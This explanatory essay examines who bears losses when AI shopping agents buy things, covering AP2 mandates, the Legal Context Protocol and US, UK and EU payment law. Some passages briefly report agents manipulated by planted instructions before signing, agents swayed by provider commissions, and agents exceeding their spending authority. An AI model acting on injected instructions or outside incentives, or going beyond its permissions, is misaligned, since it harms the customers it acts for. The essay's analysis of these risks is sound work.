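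The non-refundable fare may have been the right choice. If a fully refundable fare cost 1,790 dollars, the flights and hotel would have come to 3,030 dollars, so the budget gave the agent a reason to choose the cheaper ticket. The refundable fare is cheaper on average only if the family has more than a 23% chance of cancelling (the 410-dollar price difference divided by 1,790 dollars). The family may know of a reason they might cancel, such as a grandparent's illness, but the agent won't know unless somebody tells it.

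The insurance might be sensible too, because it could cover the family's non-refundable fare. But an agent whose provider earns a commission on insurance has a reason to add it whether or not it helps the family. A rule that makes the agent ask about every extra can't detect that motive.

A budget limit still works when a trip is split into separate charges, as long as the software adds them up. The danger is that the agent books only part of the trip, such as a non-refundable flight to a town where the last hotel room has just been taken.

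*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent that books a family holiday badly on a budget of 5,000 dollars. The agent picks the wrong weekend for the flights and a hotel that is a 40-minute journey from the beach. When the airline's agent replies with a counteroffer that leaves out checked bags without drawing attention to the change, the family's agent accepts it. Software could catch the wrong weekend by comparing dates, and the missing bags by comparing the order before and after the negotiation. It could check the distance to the beach only if the family had set a maximum.

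Nobody can list every such condition. A law firm's summary on the legal news site Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of a traveller's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A rule that made the agent stop and ask before filling in any unstated detail would catch this. But the agent would also have to ask about seats, meals and departure times, and the traveller might find it easier to book the trip without it.

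Software can use a model to estimate which details matter. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If its output is that they don't justify a purchase, the software holds the agent at "confirm". This should interrupt the shopper less often than asking about everything, but the second model can't account for a concern that the shopper never stated.

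The purchase also depends on which agent the customer uses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a simulated store and found that market shares for the same products differed greatly between models. A customer who keeps the same budget and instructions may therefore get different purchases after the provider changes the model.

### Would better mandates and records be enough?

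Some people think the answer is to record more of what the customer wants and carry it through the whole transaction. Fortune's article proposes five measures:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to the task
- links between the records of the companies involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal later changes

This would probably work for the shirt, because the instruction was explicit and the only problem was that the shop and the payment service couldn't see it.

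Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and founder of Integria AI, argues that authorising an agent to spend doesn't authorise it to judge. A signed AP2 mandate can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites tests by Debi and colleagues in which planted instructions manipulated an agent's reasoning before it signed. Every signature was valid, but the mandate no longer reflected what the user wanted.

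*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of shop websites' readiness for agents, makes the related criticism that mandate protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. Settling a dispute may require evidence of what the agent saw and accepted, and part of that evidence depends on what the shop published before the sale.

Wagman would keep mandates but wants them to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions, such as asking before buying anything non-refundable. That would help the family if they thought of the condition in advance. When a loss comes from something they didn't think of, somebody still has to decide who pays, and AP2's signatures don't settle that. Good records still matter in those cases because they are often the only evidence of what the customer asked for.

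### The Legal Context Protocol

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open standard for recording the terms of an agent's purchase. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large US arbitration service, developed LCP with the company Integra Ledger and announced it on 24 June in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Google, IBM and Circle are among the founding contributors.

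In the protocol described in the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent retrieves the seller's terms, calculates a hash from them and checks it against the hash quoted for the transaction. If the agent goes ahead, the software records the hash with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recalculate the hash to prove which terms applied.

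A draft of the specification from before the launch defines four levels:

1. The seller publishes the terms at a known address. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, an agent that finds them and goes ahead has consented.
2. A hash ties the exact terms to the transaction.
3. The buyer's key signs the hash, which creates a record of explicit acceptance.
4. The terms also specify how and where the parties will settle disputes.

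In the holiday example, LCP could prove that the fare was non-refundable when the agent bought it. This would protect the family if the airline later changed its terms. If the family just didn't want a non-refundable fare, the same record would help the airline by showing that the family's agent had accepted one.

The association describes LCP as an audit trail that doesn't sit in the payment path or block a deal. PYMNTS reports that LCP halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the association's description of its own system is better evidence. Any halt would have to come from the buyer's software, perhaps from the draft's Buyer Policy, which states how far the agent's authority extends.

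The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) doesn't make an agreement enforceable either. Its *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase at the first level commits the person it acts for. Consumer law can also override terms that the agent accepted.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make transfers.

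The official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If the same rule covers agents, the family rather than the bank would bear the cost of the 2,780-dollar holiday, just as they would if the agent had exceeded its limits and spent 3,500 dollars.

The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an agent isn't obviously one. A court could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the card details, or treat the agent as a tool the consumer used to pay. Either way, the consumer would probably bear the loss.

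Withdrawing permission in the agent's app may not be enough, because the exception requires notice to the bank. A customer who wants to stop an agent should therefore withdraw permission in the app and also notify the bank.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to 50 dollars. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* excludes from this limit any use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the person reasonably seemed to others to have permission. Whether someone has such authority depends on state law. Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives someone their card is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

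But credit card customers can also dispute a charge under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* if they didn't accept the goods or services, or if the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. This includes late delivery and the wrong quantity. If the customer reports that nothing arrived, the card issuer can't reject the claim without a reasonable investigation.

The holiday is harder to dispute, because the airline supplied exactly the ticket the agent ordered. The family could argue that they never accepted the ticket. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) refers to acceptance by the consumer or the consumer's "designee", and the airline could argue that the agent was the designee.

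Loading an agent's wallet in advance can also remove the customer's right to dispute a purchase. The commentary generally protects a purchase made through a payment service if the card funds the full amount at the time, but it doesn't protect one paid from a balance the customer topped up earlier. Customers have 60 days from the card statement to raise a dispute, and that period may end before a holiday booked months ahead begins.

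*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a card issuer can often reverse a purchase if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. Regulation Z does let issuers choose not to hold a cardholder liable, but customers can't count on this because of the commentary on exceeded authority.

According to Mondaq's summary, the merchant usually bears the loss when a customer wins a dispute. A customer who merely dislikes the agent's choice therefore has a reason to describe the purchase as a failed delivery. Large merchants can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones may lack the bargaining power. Some shops try to keep the risk with the customer. For example, PYMNTS reports that Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

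*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares a customer who disowns an agent's purchase with *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong statement about fares. It proposes that merchants admit only registered agents. Registration would show whose agent made the purchase and what authority it had, but not whether the customer would have wanted what it bought.

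### Business transfers and UCC Article 4A

The euro invoice falls outside these consumer rules. In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers, and every state has adopted it in nearly the same form. According to Mondaq's summary, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

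Whether the firm or its bank bears the loss therefore depends on the security procedure, not on the firm's payment policy. If the agent sends 48,000 euros with valid credentials, the firm can't recover the money from the bank by showing that its own cap was 6,000 dollars. A cap that the bank has agreed to apply is much more useful, because the bank would have to stop any payment that exceeds it.

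### The card networks' rules

Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance on agents' purchases in 2026. Mondaq's summary gives details only for Visa, which requires agent payment providers to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect the permission the user gave, and keep records of each transaction.

The limits do matter here, because a provider that ignores them risks penalties from the network. Even a provider that follows the rules can face claims from customers that it broke their contract or exceeded their permission. Any penalties go to the network, so they don't reimburse the family for the holiday.

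### The UK and the EU

Under UK and EU payment law, a bank must normally refund a payment if the payer did not consent to it in the way agreed with the bank. Customers have no general right to a refund for a payment they authorised and later regret. If a standing permission to an agent counts as consent, the customer has authorised the payment for any holiday the agent books within the permission's limits. A payment above those limits would give the customer an argument for a refund, though the bank could reply that it received a valid login and code.

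According to Thoughtworks, the Bank of England has warned that existing frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and has raised the need for circuit breakers or kill switches. Such controls would limit losses but wouldn't determine who has to cover them.

### The customer and the agent's provider

US payment law leaves disputes between a customer and the agent's provider largely to contracts and general legal principles. According to Mondaq's summary, the result depends on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The customer has a good claim if the agent spent more than the limit. The claim is weaker if the purchase was within the limit, but the customer can still argue that some conditions were too obvious to state, such as leaving enough time to catch a connecting flight.

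| Payment | Do the limits decide the matter between customer and bank? | How do they affect a claim against the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card, Regulation E | No, the customer probably pays until the bank receives notice | They are evidence of what the customer authorised |
| US credit card, Regulation Z | Usually not, although the customer can dispute a failed delivery | The same, and a refund from the merchant may make the claim unnecessary |
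| US business transfer, Article 4A | No, unless the bank agreed to apply them | The firm's contract with the provider may exclude the claim |
| Purchase under Visa's agent rules | No, the rules add duties for the provider | Failure to enforce them supports the claim but doesn't guarantee a refund |
| UK or EU payment | Possibly, as evidence of consent | Payment law doesn't settle it |

Contracts often favour the AI provider. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase, which avoids part of the problem. Wagman says the Wallet's terms leave merchants responsible for delivery and returns and let users dispute card charges as usual.

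On 18 November a senior New York enforcement attorney warned that such terms of service might not fully protect an agent's makers from lawsuits, as Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*. The attorney named product liability, the law on defective products, as one possible basis for consumers' claims. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney, probably the same one, said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. These remarks, made at a banking conference, are not binding, and the family's agent didn't exceed any instruction.

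In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) consider liability unclear. They doubt that product liability law is ready for systems whose behaviour can change after release. They expect that when customers give agents broad permissions, account holders will bear the cost of unexpected payments and payment firms will bear the cost of disputes.

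Two US Senate bills address other parts of the problem. According to Fortune, the AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It wouldn't expressly require records that link the companies involved in a purchase. Dickinson Wright says the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, could make developers and businesses liable when their agents hack something. That wouldn't help someone with an unwanted hotel booking.

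Wagman suggests assigning each loss in advance to whoever could have prevented it most easily. For the flights on the wrong weekend, that is the agent's provider, whose software could have compared two dates. For the checked bags, it is the airline, which could have stated the change clearly in its counteroffer. The non-refundable fare is harder to assign, because the family could have mentioned that they might cancel and the agent could have asked. If providers had to pay for such fares, they would probably make their agents ask every time, and customers would have to answer even when they wanted the cheapest ticket.
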